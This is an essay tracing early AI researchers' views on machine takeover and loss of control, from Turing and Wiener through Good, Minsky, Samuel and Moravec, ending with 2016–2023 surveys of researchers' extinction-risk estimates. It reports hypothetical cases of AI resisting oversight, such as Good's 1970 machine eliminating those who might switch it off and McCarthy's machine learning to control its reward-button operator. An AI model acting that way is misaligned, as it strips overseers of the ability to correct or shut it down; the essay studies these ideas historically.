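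There is good evidence that the belief was unusual. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* says that Turing knew he was contradicting widely held assumptions about human uniqueness, and cheerfully called himself a heretic. It also records a joke at his expense: "Are mathematicians human beings?" Gonçalves (2020) traces the various versions of Turing's test to a controversy with distinguished opponents: the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and Hartree. Polanyi and Jefferson took part in a discussion at Manchester in October 1949, and rough notes of it survive in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. In the notes, Newman tells Polanyi that logic cannot settle the matter. Newman thought that the case against machines had to rest on a belief that they could do nothing radically new, and that people should investigate that belief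 by experiment.

American researchers met the same disbelief. In a later review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade ordinary physicists, biologists or electrical engineers to fund it. He also remarked that physicists forced to think about AI tend to reinvent it for themselves, and that some then expect it to be easy while others expect it to be impossible.

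This explanation also implies that outsiders would start to worry once they came to believe in intelligent machines, and they did. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) describes warnings from prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, after AI had begun to make rapid progress again. He considers their knowledge of AI questionable, but believing in intelligent machines was enough to make them worry.

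Not everyone who worked with computers believed that machines would surpass people, though. Hartree, a computer pioneer, rejected the idea. McCarthy thought machines probably would surpass people, but he expected people to stay in control. Other scientists also vastly outnumbered AI researchers, so even if only a small percentage of them worried, there could have been more of them than worried AI researchers. The explanation therefore works only if AI researchers were also more likely to write about their worries. That seems a safe assumption, because few biologists had any reason to write about computers.

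### Programs that surprised their makers

Researchers could watch machines do things nobody had planned, while the public mostly heard that computers only follow instructions. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, though he said this was largely because his own calculations were hasty. If such surprises caused the worry, the researchers who wrote the most experimental programs should have been the most worried.

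Not many early proponents were AI researchers. Samuel was a researcher, and he told Wiener not to worry. McCarthy writes in his review that Samuel, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Alex Bernstein had already written programs by the Dartmouth meeting in the summer of 1956. None of the four is in the table. Wiener is, but McCarthy says that Wiener did not think of AI as a matter of programming computers. Turing gave his warning in 1951, before anyone had a learning program as good as Samuel's.

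Unexpected behavior in programs gave the argument better examples than Butler's steam engines, but it doesn't explain well who became worried. A programmer who finds the cause and fixes it the same day may well become more confident that machines can be controlled.

### A few people who knew one another

Turing, Good and Michie worked together as codebreakers, so the worry may have spread within a small circle of friends. Newman recruited Michie to attack the German ciphers known as "Fish". IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* says that Michie and Good greatly extended what the new electronic machines could do. It also traces Michie's lifelong interest in AI, particularly in machines that learn, to his contact with Turing. Michie and Turing played chess once a week in a pub near Bletchley Park, according to Michie's son in *What did you do during the war?*

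In Britain, these friendships help explain why Good took up the subject, and why Michie chose Good's paper as reading for the Serbelloni meeting and asked his colleagues about takeover when nobody else had. They are not a full explanation, because Newman belonged to the same circle at Bletchley and Manchester and is not known for any warning about machine takeover.

The influence of earlier thinkers explains much less about researchers in America. Minsky knew Wiener and von Neumann personally, but he told McCarthy that neither had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas. McCarthy once asked a panel on the history of the field, perhaps in 1979, who had read Turing's 1950 paper early in their work on AI, and nobody said they had. McCarthy thought the paper became well known only after James R. Newman reprinted it in an anthology in 1956. Minsky's doubts about control in 1966 therefore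 probably did not come from Turing, though they could have come from Good, whose paper had appeared the year before.

The sociologist James Fleck described the wider network of AI researchers as an "establishment" whose members had enough in common to count as a community. Powell uses this idea to explain who attended the Serbelloni meeting. Michie looked for variety but mostly invited people from leading AI laboratories and the companies around them. The villa's director complained afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

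McCarthy reviewed Fleck's account too. He agreed that the American pioneers had met early, formed lasting research groups and become authorities, but found it "hard to see how it could have been otherwise." He wanted a fuller history to include people whose ideas had failed or found no acceptance. This is a fair request, because a history of only the people who succeeded can make any field look exclusive.

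People's views of the danger do not seem to have depended on whether they belonged to the establishment. McCarthy wanted to wait, and Michie wanted more education and debate. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who helped found Michie's department and whose paper was the model for the meeting, thought machine intelligence should differ substantially from human intelligence to avoid the worst effects on society. The network determined who took part in the discussions and whose papers they read, which would matter a great deal if people outside it had better arguments.

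### Attention and money

Researchers could also have talked about takeover because it made their work sound important. If they did it to win funding, the warnings should appear in their proposals. McCarthy recommended that historians read such old proposals, along with the memoranda in which funders explained their decisions, because these documents often record hopes that never reached a published paper.

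The Dartmouth proposal did not mention losing control of machines, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the project. Much larger sums came from ARPA through the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued around 1960 that the research would be useful to the military, which was building large command and control systems without supporting the science they relied on. ARPA offered him an office and a budget to fix this. When Michie feared for his funding, he emphasized the benefits of machine intelligence more than before.

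According to an article in Technology's Stories, researchers made many promises during AI's first two booms and rarely kept them, but the promises were essential to the field's funding. The need for funding explains bold forecasts of what machines would do, which could make people nervous. It doesn't explain warnings, because no funder before 1970 appears to have paid anyone more for saying that machines might take over.

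Attention is a more plausible motive than money. Wiener's lecture made headlines, and magazines kept returning to the subject. But he had turned down the chance to combine his drafts for *The New York Times*, which would be odd if he mainly wanted publicity.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Researchers who depended on public money also had a reason not to mention machine takeover. If that kept them quiet, one would expect more worry in private than in print, as Michie's poll found. One would also expect the people who spoke up to be those with the least to lose.

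This fits fairly well. Wiener was a famous mathematician whom the founders of AI were avoiding anyway. Good made his career mainly in statistics, and Turing's reputation in mathematics did not depend on thinking machines. Minsky, whose laboratory relied on ARPA, is an exception, but he was also the most guarded of the four. But four people are far too few to establish a pattern, and Samuel and McCarthy seem to have believed the reasons they gave for not being alarmed.

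Pride in their work could have kept researchers quiet about a danger even if they weren't deliberately hiding anything. Michie wrote that he believed reason, knowledge and the technological extension of human powers were, on balance, forces for good. A researcher who believes this about his own field may examine a danger less closely than an outsider would.

Critics inside the field met a hostile reception. In 1976 Weizenbaum accused his colleagues of failing to question their effect on humanity, and mocked them as the "artificial intelligentsia". Michie expected committed scientists to react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". This hostility came too late to silence anybody in the 1960s, but it gave researchers another reason for caution afterwards.

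### How each side explained the other

People on both sides often explained their opponents' views by their motives. Turing thought intellectuals denied that machines could think because they valued their own superiority. Mortimer Taube, who had directed research divisions at the Library of Congress and ran a data-processing business, argued the reverse in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), comparing the search for thinking machines to astrology. Unlike forgers, the researchers apparently believed in what they were doing as science, so he did not call them ordinary frauds.

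Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, wrote *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960) to calm the dispute over whether machines could be intelligent. He did not expect to persuade people who denied it, but he asked them to tolerate research on the question because he thought their hostility was holding it back. Researchers who still had to ask for tolerance were in a poor position to publicize the dangers of their work.

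The argument about motives was just as harsh in the 1970s, when Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy had attributed his book to new-left politics. Powell objects to histories that divide everybody into pioneers and critics, and borrows the broader term "discontents" from Shunryu Colin Garvey, a scholar of science and technology. Garvey uses it for people who doubt, challenge, reject or try to reform AI, wherever they work. By that definition, Michie was both a discontent and an establishment figure, and Good's 1965 paper suggests that he was too.

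### Whether talk of takeover serves the industry

In 2026, critics of AI companies revived the explanation based on attention and money. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to unwelcome science by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about risks that may arise in the future.

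Critics give different accounts of how the warnings benefit the companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems worth an enormous share of society's resources, and that the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, also thinks the warnings advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* adds that companies may want to impress investors before selling shares, or to attract engineers from a culture where such fears are common. It also cites the investor David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would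 hold back smaller competitors.

Commercial interest cannot explain where the belief came from, because Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell and Butler was a sheep farmer. It could explain why the belief later received so much publicity.

The claim that warnings are advertising also doesn't fit every company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI. Both companies were among the largest selling AI, and they would have had reason to issue warnings if warnings were such good advertising. By April, Olson (2026) was arguing in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and that executives had moved on to frightening people about their jobs. Talk of extinction had returned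 by September, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. He no longer worked for either company, so his warning is hard to describe as a pitch for his employer.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that people in the AI labs sincerely believe in the danger and discuss it among themselves on nights and weekends. It adds that almost anything a company says will sound suspicious. When a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics interpret the warning as either hypocrisy or marketing.

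*Dear A.I. Companies* argues that companies that believed their own warnings would stop and get others to stop, so those that carry on must have other motives. But a company may sincerely believe the warnings and still carry on because it believes a rival would build the machine anyway. That might be a bad excuse, and it applies the 1966 argument about competing nations to businesses.

Sincerity does not fully answer the critics either, because a company can profit from its employees' honest fears by hiring people who have them and giving them a platform. Denials can also serve a company's interests. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers to managers who would not have wanted to hear that computers might replace them. There is no evidence that this affected what he wrote, and it does not make his argument about subsidiary intentions any better or worse.

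People's motives matter when they ask others to take their word for something. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger. But when an argument states its premises, anyone can check them, whatever the motives of the person making it.

### What expertise adds to a forecast about control

A forecast that people will lose control depends on what machines will be able to do, whether their builders can make them behave as intended, and how governments, companies and voters will respond. Researchers know most about the first two but have no particular training in the third. Whether the outcome would be bad is not a technical question.

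Even in their own field, the researchers' skill at building machines did not make them good at predicting dates, as Good's and Simon's wrong predictions showed. It helped more with claims about what is possible. McCarthy challenged the philosophers and sociologists who doubted AI to name the easiest task they thought a computer could not do, which researchers could then try to program. Nobody can settle the question of control as easily, because a test on a weak machine may not show how a much stronger one would behave.

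Powell argues that the Serbelloni group's successful predictions, such as cut-throat international competition and programs that nobody understands, owed nothing to technical expertise. Researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic methods the group had in mind, and the harms came from neural networks. Powell's argument is convincing about competition, which a political scientist could have predicted at least as well, but less convincing about programs that nobody understands. Minsky had reached that conclusion from the way programmers worked, and it turned out to hold for a kind of program he was not describing. Expertise seems to have helped there, even though the experts were wrong about the method.

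The same distinctions apply to people inside AI companies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and says that Coxon can speak about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking because he worked there for about three years. Marcus regards some of Coxon's other claims as speculation or outside his expertise, and he rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 outright.

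Staff at the leading AI companies now have an advantage that Samuel lacked, because they work with models that their companies have not yet released. Samuel published the workings of his checkers program in a journal, so Wiener could build an argument on it and other people could judge which of them was right. Company staff may have better evidence about the danger than anyone else, but until they publish it, outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

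## What the early researchers believed later in life

An expert's warning deserves more trust if he stood by it for decades as machines improved, or if he came to it after first believing otherwise. Turing and Wiener died too soon to do either, Turing in 1954, three years after his radio talks, and Wiener in 1964, the year *God and Golem, Inc.* appeared. Good and Samuel both returned in old age to what they had written about control in the 1960s. Good had become much more pessimistic, while Samuel's view had barely changed.

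### Good's note of 1998

In 1998, when Good was in his early eighties, he won the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. He supplied a playful third-person biography of himself, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that he went to Virginia Tech to talk to Good's friends soon after Good died on 5 April 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for about thirty years, recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and she gave Barrat a copy of the biography.

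In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which said that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that those were his words "during the Cold War" and that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". His reason was that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He added that "we are lemmings", and that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

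This was less of a change than Barrat, who had always counted Good among the optimists, suggests when he calls it a U-turn. Good had mentioned extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and described in 1970 a machine that got rid of the people who might switch it off. The change by 1998 was in his opinion of governments. As late as 1970 he had hoped that rival countries would cooperate, but in the note their rivalry is the reason nobody can stop, much as in the 1966 argument about "mechanical ministers".

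His mention of the Cold War may point to a second reason. When nuclear war seemed likely, a machine that could prevent it might have been worth a large risk. Suppose humanity had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself without the machine, and that the machine would remove this danger but had a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Building it would then be safer than not building it. If humanity's chance of destroying itself fell to 5 per cent, building the machine would be more dangerous than not building it, even though the risk from the machine had not changed. Good did not explain the remark, so this is a guess. This explanation also leaves out his claim that people could no longer prevent a takeover.

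Good had come to accept that people would lose control of the machines, and he suspected the result would be as bad as possible. He seems to have given up on doing anything about it. In 1970 he had wanted an association to discuss safeguards, but he proposed nothing in the note.

It is unclear when Good changed his mind. In a 1996 interview with Banks, a statistician and former pupil, he traced his 1965 paper to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which he had evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. He talked about artificial neurons and their radio transmitters but did not mention any danger. Asked about his current work, he named a search for numerical patterns in the masses of subatomic particles and a theory of legal responsibility. He may have changed his mind in the following two years, or he may have been worried for a long time without thinking it worth raising.

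The note is also short and partly a joke. Good spent much of his career studying how far evidence should shift an opinion, but he gave no probability of extinction and did not say what had persuaded him. Others have suggested reasons. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, writes that Good changed his mind because machines would rewrite their own programs and weaken any rule that kept them friendly to people. That is a respectable argument, but the passage Gray quotes mentions only international competition. Gray also says Good wrote "super-intelligent" in 1965, but the paper uses "ultra-intelligent".

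### Samuel's comments on Wiener

Samuel had a similar chance to reconsider. In January 1981 P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, sent him material on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a fairly hopeful paper Wiener wrote in 1952. Samuel returned his revised comments on 4 March. He told Masani that he had found it very difficult to differ with Wiener as much as he did "and still to write a satisfactory review".

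The drafts support this. In one, Samuel (1981) wrote that people who followed Wiener's point of view were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". In another, he was more polite about the 1952 paper but wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. The surviving file does not show which version Masani received.

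Samuel conceded that the handling of information had advanced far beyond Wiener's expectations. In 1952 Wiener had doubted that computers would soon turn speech into writing, translate between languages or do the work of filing clerks and librarians without human help. Automatic factories had fallen short of what Wiener expected. Hardly anyone in the early 1950s had understood how much a factory worker relies on sight. Samuel said computers were a million times faster than the brain and much more reliable, and that their components were becoming a million times smaller.

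These concessions make Samuel's conclusion harder to defend. By his account, Wiener was calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far simpler than brains. On that basis Wiener had written that the danger lay in machines that embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not machines with a will of their own. Samuel granted that the gap in complexity had narrowed but said the conclusion was "still valid". He needed a new reason for it, and apparently relied on the one he had given in 1960, that machines have no will. But a machine that embodies its owner's stupidity is what Wiener described in 1960, when he warned about badly stated purposes. Samuel also remarked that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession.

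Samuel's best evidence was that two decades had passed without the disasters Wiener expected. This evidence would be stronger if the machines Wiener feared had been in use, but Samuel himself said they were not. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, the draft of a talk he wrote at 81, Samuel (1983) quoted a standard handbook's verdict that learning was "not noticeable in AI systems". He thought this was still correct, and he was embarrassed that the handbook gave so much space to twenty-year-old work, most of it his own. Wiener's argument began with machines that learn, so it could hardly have been tested by 1981.

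In the talk Samuel also reviewed his 1964 predictions of what computers would be like in 1984. He had done well on hardware, including the spread of small personal machines connected to large stores of data, but on AI he had "completely missed the mark". He had expected computers to learn from experience and converse freely with their owners, and he judged that both were nearly as far off as they had been twenty years earlier. He blamed the field for neglecting learning. He pointed out that children pick up speech whether or not their parents try to teach them, and he wanted researchers to treat language in machines the same way.

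That was good advice, since the leading systems of 2026 learned language from examples, not from rules people wrote. But it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that people would control computers. He told his audience that computers have no instinctive desires but are "obedient servants", which will learn if people tell them to and tell them how. A parent whose child learns to talk "willy-nilly" has much less control than that over what the child will talk about. Although his checkers program had already beaten him, Samuel also repeated a paradox from his 1962 paper: to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine".

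### Shannon and a quotation in two halves

People often combine two separate remarks by Claude Shannon, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth project, into a single quotation in which he looks forward to the day when robots keep people as pets.

In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview published in *Omni* that August, Liversidge (1987) asked Shannon whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon said he did not: "I am rooting for machines." His wife Betty remarked that this made some people very angry. Shannon added that he didn't know whether machines would replace people, but that within a century or so they might do almost everything better. Later, Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, and that he could visualise a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans."

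By 1 March 2001, five days after Shannon's death, a message was circulating that quoted the two remarks back to back and in reverse order. Fehlinger (2001) passed it on in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* joins the remarks into one sentence and presents it as a warning about superintelligent AI. Joining them makes Shannon seem to hope that people will become pets. In the interview, he cheered for chess programs and made the forecast about pets separately, without saying whether he liked it.

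Three years earlier, in 1984, Shannon had made a bolder joke. He set four goals for AI to reach by 2001, according to a caption from a biography of him reproduced in Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024). One program was to become world chess champion (a computer did beat the champion in 1997), another to have a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, another to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another to pick stocks that beat the prime interest rate by 50 per cent. He called the last goal the most important. Shannon said that reaching these goals could begin "a phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of a friendlier species, the computer. His biographers think he was only half joking.

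Shannon gave his plainest answer on 2 November 1989, when John Horgan interviewed him for *Scientific American*. *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* quotes him as saying that machines might plausibly be "beyond humans" in a few decades. But he was not really worried about their taking over, because "so long as we build them, they won't take over." That reason applies only while people build the machines. Good's argument concerned the point at which people stop because the machines do it better, and Shannon's remark offers no reassurance about what happens then.

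### Minsky's second thoughts

The line about pets that most people associate with Minsky, printed in *Life* in 1970, is unreliable. His afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, a story about hackers in a shared computer world, is better evidence of his view. Longterm Wiki reproduces a passage from the original 1983 text, where he wrote that "the ultimate risk" would come when people design programs that pursue goals and make themselves "grow increasingly powerful". He thought people would be tempted to do this, and he called them greedy and lazy.

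Minsky was worried about a mistake rather than a revolt. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. All his examples came from fiction. Williamson's robots and Jones's computer set out to protect people, HAL concludes that its crew cannot properly appreciate the mission, and the villain of Vinge's story develops new ambitions of its own. Fictional examples can't show that any of this is likely, but Minsky combined Good's idea of a self-improving machine with Wiener's idea of a machine given a badly stated purpose more directly than either man had.

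The copy of Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984) usually found online was, according to a note at the top, revised considerably for the web by Minsky himself. Anyone who quotes the afterword should check which version they have.

Minsky was clearly more worried by the early 1980s than in 1966, when he had left open whether people could keep control. Minsky (1994) took up a different subject in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, arguing that people who want longer lives and greater wisdom will have to change their bodies and brains, and that "eventually we will entirely replace our brains". Bernal had made much the same forecast in 1929. People who become machines need not fear that machines will replace them, but the article does not withdraw Minsky's earlier warning about careless design, which would still apply to any program that people built alongside their new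 brains.

Minsky discussed self-modifying machines at least once more. NPR's *Marvin Minsky, who pioneered artificial intelligence research, dies at age 88* includes an undated recording in which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tells him that future machines will be part human because people will have made them. Minsky replies that the machines might decide that what they inherited from people makes them slow, and "rewrite all the code". Kurzweil nevertheless remembered him as an optimist who expected AI to improve the world.

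The former associate who warned Horgan about Minsky's outrageous remarks in 1993 also told him to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark, and not to use it "if he doesn't say it three times". Minsky wrote about losing control in 1966 and again in the 1980s, and the recording is arguably a third time. In his last months he was more concerned with how little the field had done than with losing control. *Marvin Minsky Reflects on a Life in AI* (Hamacher, 2015) reports that two decades of progress had not much impressed him. *God, Artificial Intelligence and the Passing of Marvin Minsky* (Kuhn) records that he died on 24 January 2016.

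### McCarthy's obedient programs and Moravec's robot children

McCarthy wrote in 1972 that machines were unlikely to want power unless somebody worked hard to give them such motives. In September 1976 he argued against copying human motives. He thought that people do not usually have one goal that governs the rest. A goal often starts because it resembles something that once brought food or approval, but it then becomes independent, and a person may pursue it even against the needs that produced it. The weight people give to their long-term goals also changes when they are tired, and human motives evolved under conditions very different from those of civilisation. He concluded that giving programs such motives would be both difficult and inappropriate, and turned to obedience instead.

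This is a good argument against designing a machine to want things as people do, but it is less reassuring about a machine that acquires its goals through training. McCarthy himself wrote that people's goals drift away from whatever first rewarded them, and he had already imagined a machine that learns to control the man with the reward button. He wrote the note at 49 and lived until 2011, so we can hardly treat it as his final view.

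Hans Moravec belongs to the next generation, but he had worked in McCarthy's laboratory, and his position changed unusually little. In 1988 he conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence and recommended building them anyway. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he looked forward to a mass-produced general-purpose robot that would serve people as a "literal-minded slave". He meant the description favorably, although it combines two of Wiener's worries.

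In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful during the 1990s, which should make robots with the senses and movement of a reptile possible. He expected robots that learn like mammals to follow over the next half century. Good had thought that building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard would be most of the work. Moravec put decades between lizard-level machines and the machines that would succeed people, which would leave much more time to prepare.

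Moravec did not want the time for prevention. In 1995 he told *Wired* that people can change themselves but can also build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions". According to the headline, preserved in Elon University's archive of old technology predictions, robots would match people by 2040 and then displace them, but Moravec wasn't worried because the robots would love us. The magazine wrote the part about love, so it is weak evidence of what he expected. Moravec himself compared robots to children, and that comparison explains his calm better than any safeguard could. Parents expect their children to outlive them and do not call it a takeover, but they rarely die because of their children, and Moravec had admitted that these children might be dangerous.

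### Ten people compared

The later views of the remaining four are harder to trace. Solomonoff forecast dates for self-improving AI in 1985, but the dates don't show whether he thought people could control it. Michie was still trying to arrange another meeting in 1976, so he thought the subject deserved attention, whatever he expected to happen. Weizenbaum attacked his colleagues that year for their indifference to what computers did to people, a concern that didn't depend on superintelligence. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, had spoken about the risk by 1979, according to Longterm Wiki.

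| Name | Early view | Late view | Direction of change | Source for late view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (died 2009) | 1965: survival depends on building the machine | 1998: nobody can prevent a takeover, and extinction may follow | Much more pessimistic | Barrat |
| Samuel (died 1990) | 1960: a machine has no will and is no threat | 1981: Wiener's fears were largely unjustified | None | Samuel |
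| Minsky (died 2016) | 1966: people may or may not keep control | 1983: a small design error could put the machines' goals first | More worried, though later hopeful about replacing brains | Longterm Wiki, Minsky |
| Shannon (died 2001) | 1955: proposed AI research without mentioning control | 1989: no takeover so long as people build the machines | Unclear | Horgan |
| McCarthy (died 2011) | 1972: people can keep control if they take precautions | 1976: programs should not have human motives | Little or none | McCarthy's 1976 note |
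| Moravec (born 1948) | 1988: machines threaten us, but build them | 1995: robots will displace people, who can see them as children | None | Elon University |
| Solomonoff (died 2009) | 1956: took part in the Dartmouth project | 1985: self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045 | Unknown on control | Solomonoff's 1985 paper |
| Michie (died 2007) | 1973: takeover is worth asking about | 1976: still wanted another meeting | Unknown | Powell |
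| Weizenbaum (died 2008) | By 1972: the public should not rely on experts for protection | 1976: researchers ignore their effect on humanity | Perhaps more critical | Powell |
| Fredkin (died 2023) | Unknown | 1979: had spoken about the risk | Unknown | Longterm Wiki |

Moravec is the only one of these researchers not known to have died. His statements in the table are more than thirty years old, so they cannot show what he thinks of the AI systems of 2026.

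### Whether that generation still holds the view

No survey tracked whether the early generation's beliefs about a takeover changed over time. Michie came closest with his 67 respondents, but he published no names with the answers, and nobody repeated the question with the same people. A respondent who was 35 in 1972 would be 89 in 2026. Some are probably alive and may have firm opinions on the subject that no one has collected.

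The late statements survive largely by accident. Good wrote his because of an award, Samuel wrote his because a mathematician wanted comments on an old paper, and Shannon made his in answer to a journalist, though he would have preferred to show off his inventions. Good would probably still be considered an optimist if Pendleton had thrown out one short biography. Researchers who were never interviewed may have changed their minds just as completely.

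Of the six early researchers whose later views on control are reasonably clear, Good and Moravec expected people to lose control of the machines, and Minsky thought a careless mistake might be enough to cause this. Samuel, Shannon and McCarthy thought people could keep control. This resembles the even split in Michie's poll, but six famous men are not a representative sample of the profession. They disagreed even more about whether the outcome would be bad. Good suspected that humans would go extinct, while Moravec expected much the same loss of control and was content with it.

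The early researchers' reasons for their later views had little to do with new discoveries about machines. Good pointed to competition between countries, which political scientists understand better than he did. Minsky pointed to greed, laziness and careless design. Shannon and McCarthy relied on the idea that people would remain the machines' designers, and Moravec changed what he counted as a loss. Only Samuel appealed to experience, at a time when few machines could learn. Views based on incentives or values can last thirty years without any machine proving them wrong, so the fact that these researchers kept theirs is weaker evidence than it seems.

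None of the nine who have died except Fredkin lived to see ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seven months before his death.

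## What AI researchers believe now

The best figures on what current researchers believe come from surveys that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, so the answers come from across the field, including people who work on translation or robot arms and have never written about AI takeover.

### The conference surveys

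All three surveys asked people to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. The later surveys also asked some respondents more directly how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

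| Year | People who took part | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad, if such machines exist | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad, if such machines exist | 5% |
| 2022 | A random part of the 738 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | Another random part | The same, because people could not control AI | 10% |
| 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |

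The median researcher's estimate of the risk from advanced AI hardly moved in seven years, although researchers came to expect the technology much sooner. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from a year before.

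The median answer doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the direct question, gives the mean answer from 2023 as 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would have that median and mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

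Grace and colleagues found that about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

These figures are three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark. It put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This only weakly supports the researchers' view, since the models were trained on text that already contained these arguments.

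The newest survey asked AI researchers about policy. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Their answers don't show how likely they thought a disaster was. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 per cent might want to slow down, while one who thinks it is 20 per cent might want to press on because he fears that a worse company would get there first.

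### Takeover, extinction and extremely bad outcomes

In 1972 Michie asked about the risk that machines would ultimately take over human affairs, and about half of those who answered called it negligible. The recent 5 per cent figure is for extinction, which is a different event from takeover, so comparing the two results does not show that researchers have become calmer.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that machines will ever surpass people, a 50 per cent chance that they then take over, and a 12.5 per cent chance that a takeover kills everybody. Together, these imply a 40 per cent risk of takeover and a 5 per cent risk of extinction by that route. She would presumably have called the risk of takeover substantial in 1972, but with the same beliefs, her estimate of the extinction risk could have been exactly the median in 2023.

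When a survey tells researchers to assume that the machines exist, their estimate of the chance of extinction rises slightly, to about 6 per cent. That figure excludes other outcomes they may consider extremely bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. Respondents to a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 gave about a one in three chance that the outcome would be either "bad" or extremely bad.

The direct question about extinction is also ambiguous, because it includes "severe disempowerment". A researcher's answer could be 5 per cent or 40 per cent, depending on whether she counts people who live comfortably under the rule of machines as severely disempowered. Moravec, who expected robots to displace people and did not mind, might have given a very low probability while predicting a complete takeover.

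Experts do not use "loss of control" consistently either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term for AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the current discussion as "diverse and divided" and covers gradual versions in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that losing control need not be catastrophic. It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

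If 10 per cent counts as a substantial risk, about the same share of researchers were worried in 2023 as in 1972, but the 2023 respondents were judging a worse event. The field may therefore have become more worried, though Michie's 1972 poll had too many weaknesses for the comparison to be strong evidence.

### How much the wording matters

In 2022, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction from AI for any reason, but 10 per cent for extinction because people could not control AI. These medians contradict each other, because the second event is one form of the first and cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many give round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

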